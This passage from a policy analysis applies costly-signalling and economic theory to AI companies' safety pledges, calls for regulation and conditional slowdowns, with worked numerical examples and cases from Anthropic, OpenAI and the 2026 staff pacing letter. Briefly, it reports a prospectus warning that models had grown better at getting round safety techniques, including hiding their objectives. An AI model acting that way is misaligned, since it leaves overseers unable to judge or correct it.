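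Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They wrote mainly for policymakers who need to judge the intentions of companies and other governments.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the price? | An AI example from CSET |
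|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | later | yes | a public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | up front | no | a large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | later | no | continuing to account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | up front | yes | investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Imbrie and colleagues define costly signals as statements or actions that carry a penalty for the sender "if they back down". This definition fits tying hands but not sunk costs, which the sender incurs either way. The examples also need checking against Spence's condition. A public commitment to test models ties a company's hands only if somebody would notice a skipped test and punish the company. A testing facility costs the same to build whether a company is sincere or positioning itself, so building one distinguishes the two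 only if the sincere company gains more from it. Imbrie and colleagues also list licensing requirements under sunk costs. But when a government requires every developer to buy a licence, holding one is little evidence of any developer's motives.

### The delayed release of the first Claude

One case study in *Decoding Intentions* compares two developers. OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4 in March 2023, describing the model's risks and what the company had done about them. Imbrie and colleagues thought the card had done little to convince a wider public of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT's success had led competitors to rush out their own chatbots and cut corners on safety.

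Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but did not release it until March 2023. Imbrie and colleagues counted the revenue Anthropic might lose by waiting as an installment cost. They wrote that holding Claude back until another company had released something similar made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. In their view, Anthropic wanted to promote responsible industry norms and did not expect to recover the losses by gaining market share later.

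The signal was supposed to establish that account of Anthropic's motive, so the account can't be assumed. If a reputation for caution later attracted business customers, the delay was partly an investment.

On a podcast in February 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had worried about starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely, NDTV reported. He called the decision to hold Claude back "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

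Few outsiders knew in 2022 that Claude existed, so Anthropic could expect little public credit for holding it back, which supports Amodei's account. In the worked example, even the sincere company releases on time when R is close to zero, because it loses more by delaying than the safety is worth to it. A company that delays anyway must either value safety more than the sincere company in the example does or expect to lose less than 10 from the delay.

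Anthropic may well have expected to lose less from the delay than it did. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a modest research preview, and hardly anyone foresaw how many people would want a chatbot. Amodei's "very commercially expensive" describes the outcome, but only the loss Anthropic expected in 2022 bears on its motives at the time. The delay is still some of the better evidence for Anthropic's sincerity, because it chose to wait before restraint was popular, but nobody outside the company can say how large a loss it expected.

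### The quarrel on OpenAI's board

Toner was on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote this comparison as a researcher at Georgetown. In an email that the New York Times saw and Futurism quoted, Sam Altman reprimanded her for putting OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. He wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight".

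The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned within five days. Toner then left the board. She later said on a podcast that Altman had lied to other directors after the paper appeared to push her out. By her account, the paper turned a much older conflict into a crisis. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that, after years of innocuous-sounding explanations, the four directors who dismissed Altman "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

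Altman's complaint makes sense in terms of signalling. Anthropic could have criticised OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT without hurting itself, so readers would have discounted the criticism. A director of OpenAI had reasons to protect the company and could expect trouble for criticising it, so her criticism was more credible.

### Signals between developers

*Decoding Intentions* is mostly about what policymakers can learn from signals, but rival developers see the same signals. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders repair their systems. Competitors also learned from the announcement what Anthropic could now build. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

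*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish that proof. If the laboratory publishes, defenders take precautions. A rival learns that the danger is real, which makes rushing less attractive, but also infers that the laboratory may be ahead, which makes catching up more urgent. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose most when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often than others.

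The model has an awkward result for anyone who wants to reward warnings. Suppose 60 percent of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the one issuing the warning is advanced. Pursuit by the rival costs an advanced laboratory 4 and a less advanced one 2, and preparing a warning costs anything from 0 to 12, with every value equally likely. Ding's formulas then give the following:

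| Benefit to the laboratory from warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Dangers found that lead the rival to speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| 6 | 25% | 37.5% | 75% | 22.5% |

The larger reward produces 50% more warnings, but more than doubles the chance that a discovered danger leads the rival to speed up. In both rows, exactly half of the warnings come from advanced laboratories. A regulator who studied only the published warnings would see more of them, with the same mix of senders, and could miss that the race had become faster. Adding a confidential channel can reduce the problem, because some advanced laboratories will use it instead of warning publicly.

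Ding also finds a case in which voluntary warnings deserve trust. If a laboratory gains nothing from a warning except a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its willingness to pay for the warning and accept a faster rival implies that the warning reduces the risk overall. Praise, subsidies or extra sales can make this inference unreliable, because the laboratory may be warning to get them. The result is theoretical. Ding notes that it is impossible to tell from public records whether Anthropic's April announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

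*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the four mechanisms to the harder problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Sunk costs and installment costs work badly for this, because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one when its adversaries relax. The aggressive state will therefore accept any cost the restrained state accepts and delay its aggression until later.

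The same could happen between companies. The delay example assumed that being believed is worth the same to both types, but a positioning company that plans to race ahead while its rivals hold back gains more from their trust than a sincere company does. If being believed is worth two and a half times as much to the positioning company, a one-month delay can't show which type a company is, because whenever being believed is worth enough to make the sincere company delay, it is worth enough to make the positioning company delay too.

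According to Patell and Guest, tying hands can still work if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeds everything the aggressive state would gain by breaking it. They doubt that damage to its reputation would be enough. They are more hopeful about reducible costs, such as money held in escrow that the state recovers if it keeps its commitment and forfeits if it doesn't. Developers that agreed to pace themselves could make such deposits, but they would have to decide who judges a breach, and a deposit that looks large today may be small compared with the profits from a much more capable model.

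Patell and Guest also point out that intentions change, either because new people take over or because the same people change their minds as their power grows. A sacrifice by a company's current leaders is therefore weak evidence of how its later leaders will act. Leadership can also change quickly. During OpenAI's crisis, most of the directors who had dismissed Altman were off the board within days.

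### Costs that outsiders cannot see

The worked example gave both companies a known cost of 10. In practice only the company knows roughly what a delay will cost it, and it has a reason to exaggerate. A model may be late because it has faults that would put off customers, or because the company lacks the chips to serve it. If half of all models would be late anyway, a positioning company appears cautious half the time at no extra cost. An observer who thought a company 50 percent likely to be sincere could then raise that to only 67 percent after seeing a delay, even if positioning companies never delayed a model by choice.

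A company whose restraint looks voluntary may also have had little choice. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models in the summer of 2026. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the American government reportedly requested the limits. A company may agree to such a request because it is cooperative or because it fears the consequences of refusing, so its agreement does not show that it would have held back on its own.

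Rich companies can easily afford some signals of restraint. Endowing a safety institute for $100 million would be a serious sacrifice for a young company but a minor expense for Google. Wealth is less of an advantage with delays, because a company with larger sales usually loses more for each week it waits. Even so, a company with profits from other products can survive a delay that would ruin a competitor with only one product. Observers should therefore compare the sacrifice with what the company could afford, and be cautious about gifts and pledges of a fixed amount.

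The opposite problem is that some sincere companies don't signal because a delay would hurt them too much. Suppose a small developer values the safety from a month's delay at 6, like the sincere company above, but would lose 30 because its investors would leave. It will delay only if being believed is worth more than 24. If the reward is lower, it releases on time, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that doesn't care about safety.

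A sincere company may also refuse to delay because it thinks a delay would do no good. Amodei opposed a pause in 2023, arguing that nobody could have used the extra months well. If he meant it, he saw almost no value in a delay, and the test would have grouped him with executives indifferent to the danger.

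## How a call for restraint can serve the company that makes it

Some calls for restraint make money for the company that issues them, even if they don't improve its reputation. Critics of AI developers have suggested at least six ways this could happen. Outsiders can check each one against what the company proposes or does next.

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can weaken its competitors by cutting its prices until they give up, but it loses money while it waits. Salop and Scheffman (1983) pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that raising competitors' costs is often cheaper. The competitors then sell less, so the firm can immediately charge more or sell more, even if none of them closes. One method is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

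Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals that take the market price as given. Suppose a new rule adds an amount c to what a rival spends on supplying one more unit. If the dominant firm keeps its own output the same, the price rises by

c ÷ [1 + d ÷ ((1 − m) × s)]

Here m is the dominant firm's market share, d is the percentage by which customers buy less when the price rises by 1 percent, and s is the percentage by which rivals then supply more. The rule is sure to raise the dominant firm's profit if the price rises by more than the firm's average cost does.

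Suppose a leader has half the market, the elasticity of demand (d) is 1, and the elasticity of rivals' supply (s) is 2. A rule that costs rivals $10 per customer then raises the price by $5, so the leader profits if the rule costs it less than $5 per customer. If customers can easily go elsewhere and d is 4, the price rises by only $2. American AI developers are probably closer to the second case when a rule binds only them, because their customers can switch to Chinese models.

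Licences and safety tests mostly impose fixed costs, which do not depend on the number of customers. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the early theory of raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs. A testing programme that costs $20 million takes 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20 percent of the revenue of one with sales of $100 million. Requiring such a programme helps the leader mainly by driving small developers out or discouraging new ones. A leader with that aim would want the rule to cover small models too, whereas one that feared catastrophes would accept an exemption for models too weak to cause them.

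### What the leader offers to give up

Suppose a licensing rule would cost the leading developer 4 in paperwork and testing, but would burden its rivals enough to shift sales worth 7 to the leader. The leader would gain 3. Now suppose a different rule would limit the size of the leader's next training run, which would cost it 12. Even if this rule also shifted sales worth 7 from rivals to the leader, the leader would lose 5.

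| Proposal | Cost to the leader | Sales diverted to it | Effect on profit | Net benefit if it also values the added safety at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for all developers | 4 | 7 | +3 | +9 |
| Limit on its next training run | 12 | 7 | −5 | +1 |

A leading company interested only in profit would support the licence and oppose the limit. One that also valued the added safety at 6 would support both. The content of a proposal is therefore evidence about the company that makes it. Observers learn nothing from support for the licence, because both kinds of company would give it, but support for the limit suggests that a company cares about safety. Opposition to the limit is more ambiguous, because a company that sincerely valued the added safety at 4 would still lose overall from the limit and so would oppose it.

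Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a licensing agency in May 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead, so his request resembled the first row. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 is harder to classify. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for outside testers to examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic already does much of this testing, so that part would cost it little. But Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block a model's release. If Anthropic saw a one-in-ten chance of losing a release worth 80, that power would add an expected cost of 8 to the licence's 4, making the proposal as costly as the training limit. The power would cost Anthropic almost nothing if it expected to pass every test.

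The limits his September essay put forward on the rate of progress went further because they would restrict Anthropic's own training, but only if the rest of the industry agreed to them.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

When Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in 1976, he expected businesses to oppose the expensive ones. He found that some businesses feared he would get rid of those regulations. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they remove the legal competition. Yandle's oldest example is a provision in Magna Carta that required all cloth to have the same dimensions, the ones London's weavers already used.

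Yandle thought alliances between moral campaigners (the "Baptists") and commercial interests (the "bootleggers") worked best when they addressed a real public concern. The Baptists supply a respectable reason for the law, and the bootleggers supply money and organisation. For AI, the Baptists would be researchers and campaigners who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be developers who expect the rules to protect them. Yandle wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that scholars had applied the theory to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement.

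The two groups disagree about enforcement. Baptists want the police to arrest bootleggers, while bootleggers want the police to watch the bars. A developer that is only a bootlegger should therefore support a safety rule in general but resist the parts that could hurt it, such as penalties. Amodei's September plan compares evaluators inside Anthropic with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. The June proposal partly answers this objection, since a blocked release would be a serious penalty.

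Yandle also warned that new technology can leave companies constrained by the rules that once protected them. AI changes so quickly that a developer could not count on such protection for long.

### The accusation of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's Jack Clark had argued that some fear of AI was appropriate.

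Amodei replied within days that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. His reply is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to burden small companies. It is less convincing for developers that are large enough for the law to cover but still well behind the leaders.

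AI researchers had made the same accusation two years earlier. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who also invests in AI start-ups, said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Hassabis by name of attempting regulatory capture, which Hassabis publicly disputed. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found the field, replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, which did not fit a story about corporate interests.

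LeCun repeated the charge in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that state-backed Chinese hackers had used Claude. He told a worried senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him, using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence.

The June proposal lends this objection some support because it would require developers of advanced models to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. A company that publishes its weights for anyone to download could not comply, while Anthropic would have to change little because it already keeps its weights secret. Amodei's reason for the requirement is also serious, since nobody can recall published weights after discovering that a model is dangerous. A capture strategy and a sincere safety policy would both include this requirement, so it can't show which of the two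 Anthropic is pursuing. If Anthropic refused to accept an exemption for open models that independent testers had found harmless, that would be stronger evidence of a capture strategy.

The accusers also have interests. Meta was giving away its models' weights when LeCun defended open models, and Ng and Sacks invest in companies that new rules might burden.

### Warnings as advertising

Describing a product as frightening also makes it sound powerful. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. He was mainly criticizing academics and journalists who accepted companies' boasts and drew alarming conclusions from them. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw relays an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark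 Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors. Doctorow means the overblown claim that Meta has amazing technology for making people buy things. Critics who denounce Meta for controlling minds repeat the claim it makes to investors.

Vice interviewed Vinsel and extended the idea to talk of AI killing everyone. When companies issue the warnings themselves, the accusation becomes one of deliberate hype. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that Anthropic already has a marketing department, "called 'existential risk'". Quartz made a milder version of the charge in January 2026, when Amodei published a 38-page essay on AI's dangers on the day Claude received an update. Quartz called the timing "marketing-grade" but allowed that the argument might be sincere. The timing is weak evidence of a marketing motive, because Anthropic updates its products so often that most of its essays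 will appear close to a release.

If warnings work as advertising, a company should make them most prominent when it is selling something. One test is Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to give investors before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) described its warnings as perhaps the wildest that any company has made before going public. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and devoted about 94 of roughly 300 pages to threats to its business.

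Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same document and concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He wrote that the filing mentioned the risk to humanity only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. Both descriptions can be right, because the warnings were extreme for a prospectus but milder than usual for Anthropic, whose chief executive puts the chance of AI destroying humanity between 10 and 25 percent. If Anthropic had thought fear sold shares, it would have had little reason to tone down its warnings, so the document suggests that it expected investors to dislike danger.

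The prospectus can't prove Anthropic's sincerity, however. Companies list every serious risk they can think of, because shareholders may sue over one they left out. The State of AI notes that Anthropic had talked about existential risk for five years with little consequence to itself, but that a company is legally liable for what it tells investors.

Whether a warning helps the company also depends on the kind of danger it describes. A warning that a model could take down a power grid advertises the model's capability to buyers. But Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. Few businesses want to hear this about software that handles their accounts. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*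 said that such failures could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of trust among business customers.

A warning about how powerful a model is might attract customers, but a promise to slow down means they will wait longer for the next one. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the statements of September 2026 had unsettled some of the companies that build on these models. Advertising therefore explains talk of danger better than it explains talk of delay. A company that wanted only publicity could have published the warnings in the first half of Amodei's essay and left out the call to slow down.

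### Heading off a harsher law

A company may also ask for a mild rule because it fears a strict one. Suppose the mild rule would cost it $4 million and the strict one $20 million. If there is a 30 percent chance that Congress will pass the strict rule when no other is in place, doing nothing costs the company $6 million on average. If passing the mild rule would leave only a 5 percent chance that the strict one replaces it, supporting the mild rule costs $4.8 million on average, and the company should support it even if it thinks the danger is imaginary. But if the chance of the strict rule were only 15 percent without the mild one, doing nothing would cost $3 million on average, and the company should oppose both rules.

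Support that comes from this motive should rise and fall with the political threat. September 2026 fits this pattern well, because Congress was then pushing to act before an election.

Amodei's proposal in June is hard to explain as an attempt to head off stricter rules, because he asked for more than the Trump administration was planning to impose. He wanted compulsory tests and a power to block releases. The administration's order of 2 June let developers volunteer to show the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, though the Internet Governance Project notes that officials had earlier considered something closer to the approval of medicines. Amodei may have been looking further ahead, since he wrote that much stricter controls might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material, but he did not want to "get ahead of ourselves" for the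 moment.

### Short of chips, or tired of the expense

A developer that is short of chips can pass off its own delays as caution. It may even want an industry-wide limit, because that would stop rivals with more chips from using them.

Anthropic was not short of money. According to Mowshowitz, it had about $131 billion in hand before going public, had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, and would need more. Its revenue still grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, which he considered disappointing for the company. These figures show that Anthropic's demand for chips was large, but not that a lack of chips led Amodei to call for a slowdown.

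How the company uses its chips would be better evidence. A developer hiding a shortage keeps all its chips busy and speeds up again when new ones arrive, while one that is slowing for safety leaves some idle or moves them from training to safety research. Evaluators working inside the company might be able to tell which is happening.

A company may also want a slowdown because the race is expensive. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. If every developer slowed down together, each could save some of that money without falling behind the others. Salop and Scheffman found that even a strategy that raises every firm's costs equally can increase an industry's profits, provided newcomers cannot easily enter and customers have few alternatives. A company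 motivated by saving money would be just as happy with a limit that did so but did nothing for safety, and it would have no reason to slow down alone.

### Recruits and customers

AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom worry about what they are building. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic days before the September statements, had joined earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He said that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving.

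Coxon's case shows how a reputation for caution attracts staff and why it is hard to fake for long. Employees can compare what the chief executive says with what they see at work, and some will resign in public. If Anthropic's calls for restraint were only a recruiting device, the researchers closest to its safety work should be the most cynical about them. Coxon was angry about the pace, but he did not think his colleagues were pretending.

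Anthropic has also lost business by limiting how its models can be used. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. The refusal suggests that the company will give up some revenue for a principle. But declining one kind of work costs much less than slowing the development of every product, so the dispute is weak evidence of whether it would do that.

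### Two decisions about selling shares

Investors could first buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market two months after Amodei's call to slow down. The company set the price at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*, 2026). Trading opened the next day at $111.50, 34 percent above the offer price, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The underwriting banks then bought all the extra shares available to them, which brought the total sold to 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026).

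Sceptics can reasonably say that talk of restraint did Anthropic no visible harm with investors, so an insincere company could have talked the same way. But nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if Amodei had written nothing. Investors may have doubted that Anthropic would slow down, assumed that its rivals would slow down too, or valued a company that seemed less likely to cause a disaster. We can learn even less from the first-day jump, because it mostly reflects how far the company and its banks had priced the shares below what investors would pay.

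The prospectus contains better evidence for the sceptics. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic told investors that it would not act alone to pace its development, except by admitting evaluators. It also called recursive self-improvement central to its business and said it would lose to rivals without it. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". The phrase "if at all" is hard to reconcile with a business plan that fails without self-improvement, although a company can carefully pursue something it depends on. Ten days after the share sale closed, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay, which was more than the prospectus had led Mowshowitz to expect.

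OpenAI, by contrast, decided not to go public in 2026, and Altman gave safety as the reason. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, gives a less flattering explanation. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was already inclined to wait until 2027, chiefly because SpaceX's shares had jumped after their debut and then fallen quickly. Markets were also unsettled, and the war in Iran had pushed up oil prices.

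Altman may have had both reasons, but the earlier report makes the decision to wait weaker evidence of concern about safety. Suppose a sincere company would certainly have waited, and a company seeking a competitive advantage would have had a 70 percent chance of waiting because of the markets. An observer who thought the two equally likely should raise the chance that OpenAI was sincere from 50 percent to 59 percent. If the markets had been excellent and the second company's chance of waiting had been only 10 percent, the observer should have raised it to 91 percent.

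### A motive is not a refutation

A company's warning can be true even if the company profits from it. CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. The chemical company DuPont supported international limits on CFCs in the late 1980s, and it stood to make money from the substitutes.

Listeners can learn less from a company's warning when the company stands to gain from restraint. But if a developer would issue the same warning whether or not the danger were real, the warning is evidence neither for nor against the danger. A legislator who had put the chance of serious danger at 30 percent should keep that estimate rather than lower it to 10 percent because the developer is self-interested. The legislator needs information that does not depend on the developer's honesty, such as an outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

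A company can also have both commercial and sincere motives. Anthropic says it wants both. Amodei describes its strategy as showing that a developer can build carefully and succeed commercially, so that companies compete on safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Its founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board. Outside shareholders would therefore find it hard to force Anthropic to speed up, so if its leaders choose to do so, they can't easily blame shareholders.

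Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest are clearly aligned some of the time, for example when a business chooses Claude because it seems safer, although Karpf thinks they cannot be. In those cases, outsiders cannot tell from conduct which motive is stronger, and the executives themselves may not know. Someone who has spent years building a company in the belief that the world needs a careful developer at the frontier has strong reasons to keep believing it, and can do so sincerely.

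## Promises to slow down only if others do

AI companies that offer to slow down usually make a conditional pledge, a promise to slow down only if named others do too. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so, and the limits on progress in Dario Amodei's September plan depend on agreement across the industry. Some critics regard the condition as an excuse. When employees of AI companies asked the US government in July for help in slowing the industry down, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky replied, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

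### Two companies in a race

Suppose two equally advanced developers must each decide whether to race or slow down, without knowing what the other will do. Each developer scores the outcomes by everything it cares about, including profit and safety. If both race, each scores 2. If both slow down, each scores 3, because the danger falls and neither falls behind the other. A developer that slows down alone loses its customers and scores 0, while its rival scores 4.

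| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A races | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

Company A does better by racing whatever B does, since racing scores 4 rather than 3 if B slows down, and 2 rather than 0 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and score 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used to describe the AI industry in the summer of 2026.

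Now suppose racing alone is worth only 2.5, perhaps because the company fears losing control of a system it built in a hurry. A now does better by slowing down if it expects B to slow down, since 3 is more than 2.5, but it will still race if it expects B to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company will slow down without the threat of a penalty if it is confident enough that the other will too.

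Slowing down can require a lot of trust. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 3p to A on average, and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Slowing down is better only if p is above 0.8. A company that is 70 percent sure its rival will slow down would therefore race, even though it wants both of them to slow down.

A company's refusal to stop alone doesn't prove that it is insincere. If it expects its rivals to race, it will race too, whether it would gladly slow down with them or would exploit their restraint. These two kinds of company behave differently only when they are confident that their rivals will hold back.

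Promises may not create that confidence. Even in the assurance game, a company that intends to race scores 2.5 if its rival slows down and 2 if the rival races, so it wants the rival to believe its promise to slow down even though the promise is false. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the promise is not self-signalling. Inspection would help more, because a company could then see what its rival was doing.

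A binding agreement would help most, such as a court-enforced contract that takes effect only if both companies sign. A company that signs loses nothing if the other refuses, and scores 3 instead of 2 if the other accepts, so even a company in the prisoner's dilemma would sign. Its signature would reveal little about its motives, but both companies would slow down.

The example assumes the companies are level, but Karpf noted that Anthropic was ahead in September. If a joint slowdown preserved the leader's advantage, it might be worth 3.5 to the leader and only 1.5 to a company that had hoped to catch up. The second company would then refuse, because racing is worth 2 to it, and its refusal would not show that it cared less about safety.

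### A promise that may never fall due

A conditional pledge can be reasonable and still be weak evidence of sincerity. Suppose slowing down would cost a company $10 million, but there is only a 2 percent chance that its rivals will ever meet the condition. The expected cost of the pledge is $200,000, so a company that wants only a reputation for caution will make it if that reputation is worth more than $200,000. If the chance were 50 percent, the expected cost would be $5 million, and the pledge would be much better evidence of sincerity.

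Outsiders can't measure these chances precisely, but they can examine the pledge in five ways.

- Named counterparts: which companies or governments have to act? If the condition is that "the industry" slows down, a company can always point to some developer that hasn't.
- A reachable condition: could the counterparts meet it within the next year or two, and would anyone know that they had?
- A way to check compliance: who would find out if one of the parties kept training in secret?
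- A duration: how long would the slowdown last, or what would end it?
- Effort: what has the company done to bring the condition about?

A company's effort to get rivals to meet the condition is probably the most informative of these. If the chance that they will meet it rises from 2 to 30 percent, the company's expected loss from the pledge rises from 0.2 to 3. A company that only wants credit for the pledge will therefore prefer that the condition stay unlikely, while one that wants the slowdown will work to make it likelier.

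### The staff letter of July 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees described a situation much like the race game, with each company and country under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to do AI research.

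The letter had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and the think tank IFP puts the eventual number above 1,300. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. About a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names.

The letter fails most of the tests for a conditional pledge because nobody promised anything in it. Employees cannot commit their employers to a slowdown, and the signatories set no trigger or duration. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter without adding a promise. OpenAI wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy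 Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause", only the option of one.

The letter is better evidence of effort, because the signatories asked the government to help build a way to verify what rivals are doing, which a slowdown that depends on those rivals needs. Signing took little courage for most of them, because their employers supported the letter. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios. Signing was harder at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival laboratories for discussing AI in terms "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day his chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed. Zhao's signature is therefore better evidence of personal conviction than one from an employee of Anthropic, whose chief executive had also signed.

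The signatures were also unevenly spread. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, compared each company's signatures with its number of employees on LinkedIn. By his count, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. Employees who didn't sign may have agreed with the letter or never seen it. Mowshowitz also found SpaceXAI conspicuously missing. That matters more for a pledge that depends on everyone, because one developer that refuses can defeat a joint slowdown however many people have signed elsewhere.

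Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean today's security breaches to the public and the replacement of humanity to the people who signed. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and correct, since it let people sign despite disagreeing about how bad the danger was. He has a point about building a coalition, but the ambiguity also means that readers learn less from a signature about what the signatory believes.

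The signatories wrote that the world lacks the means to pace the whole frontier. But in August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argued that the American government could already require domestic companies to pace their development with little setup time, although preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. If that is right, a company that wants a slowdown in the United States could ask for a law now rather than wait for an international system.

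Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the most senior signatories, soon went further than the letter. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and that he expected and hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 6 September 2026). Pachocki wanted companies to slow down before they had an agreement, whereas most conditional pledges require the agreement first.

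### A test result as the condition

Three years earlier, Alaga and Schuett, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had proposed a condition that a single event could meet, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, developers or outside assessors would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it and not release it. The developer would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research.

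The other frontier developers would then learn of the failure, from that developer or a third party, and would take the same steps with their own similar models. While they waited, researchers would contain the dangerous model, find out why it had failed and try to make it safer. Work would resume once the models reached agreed safety thresholds.

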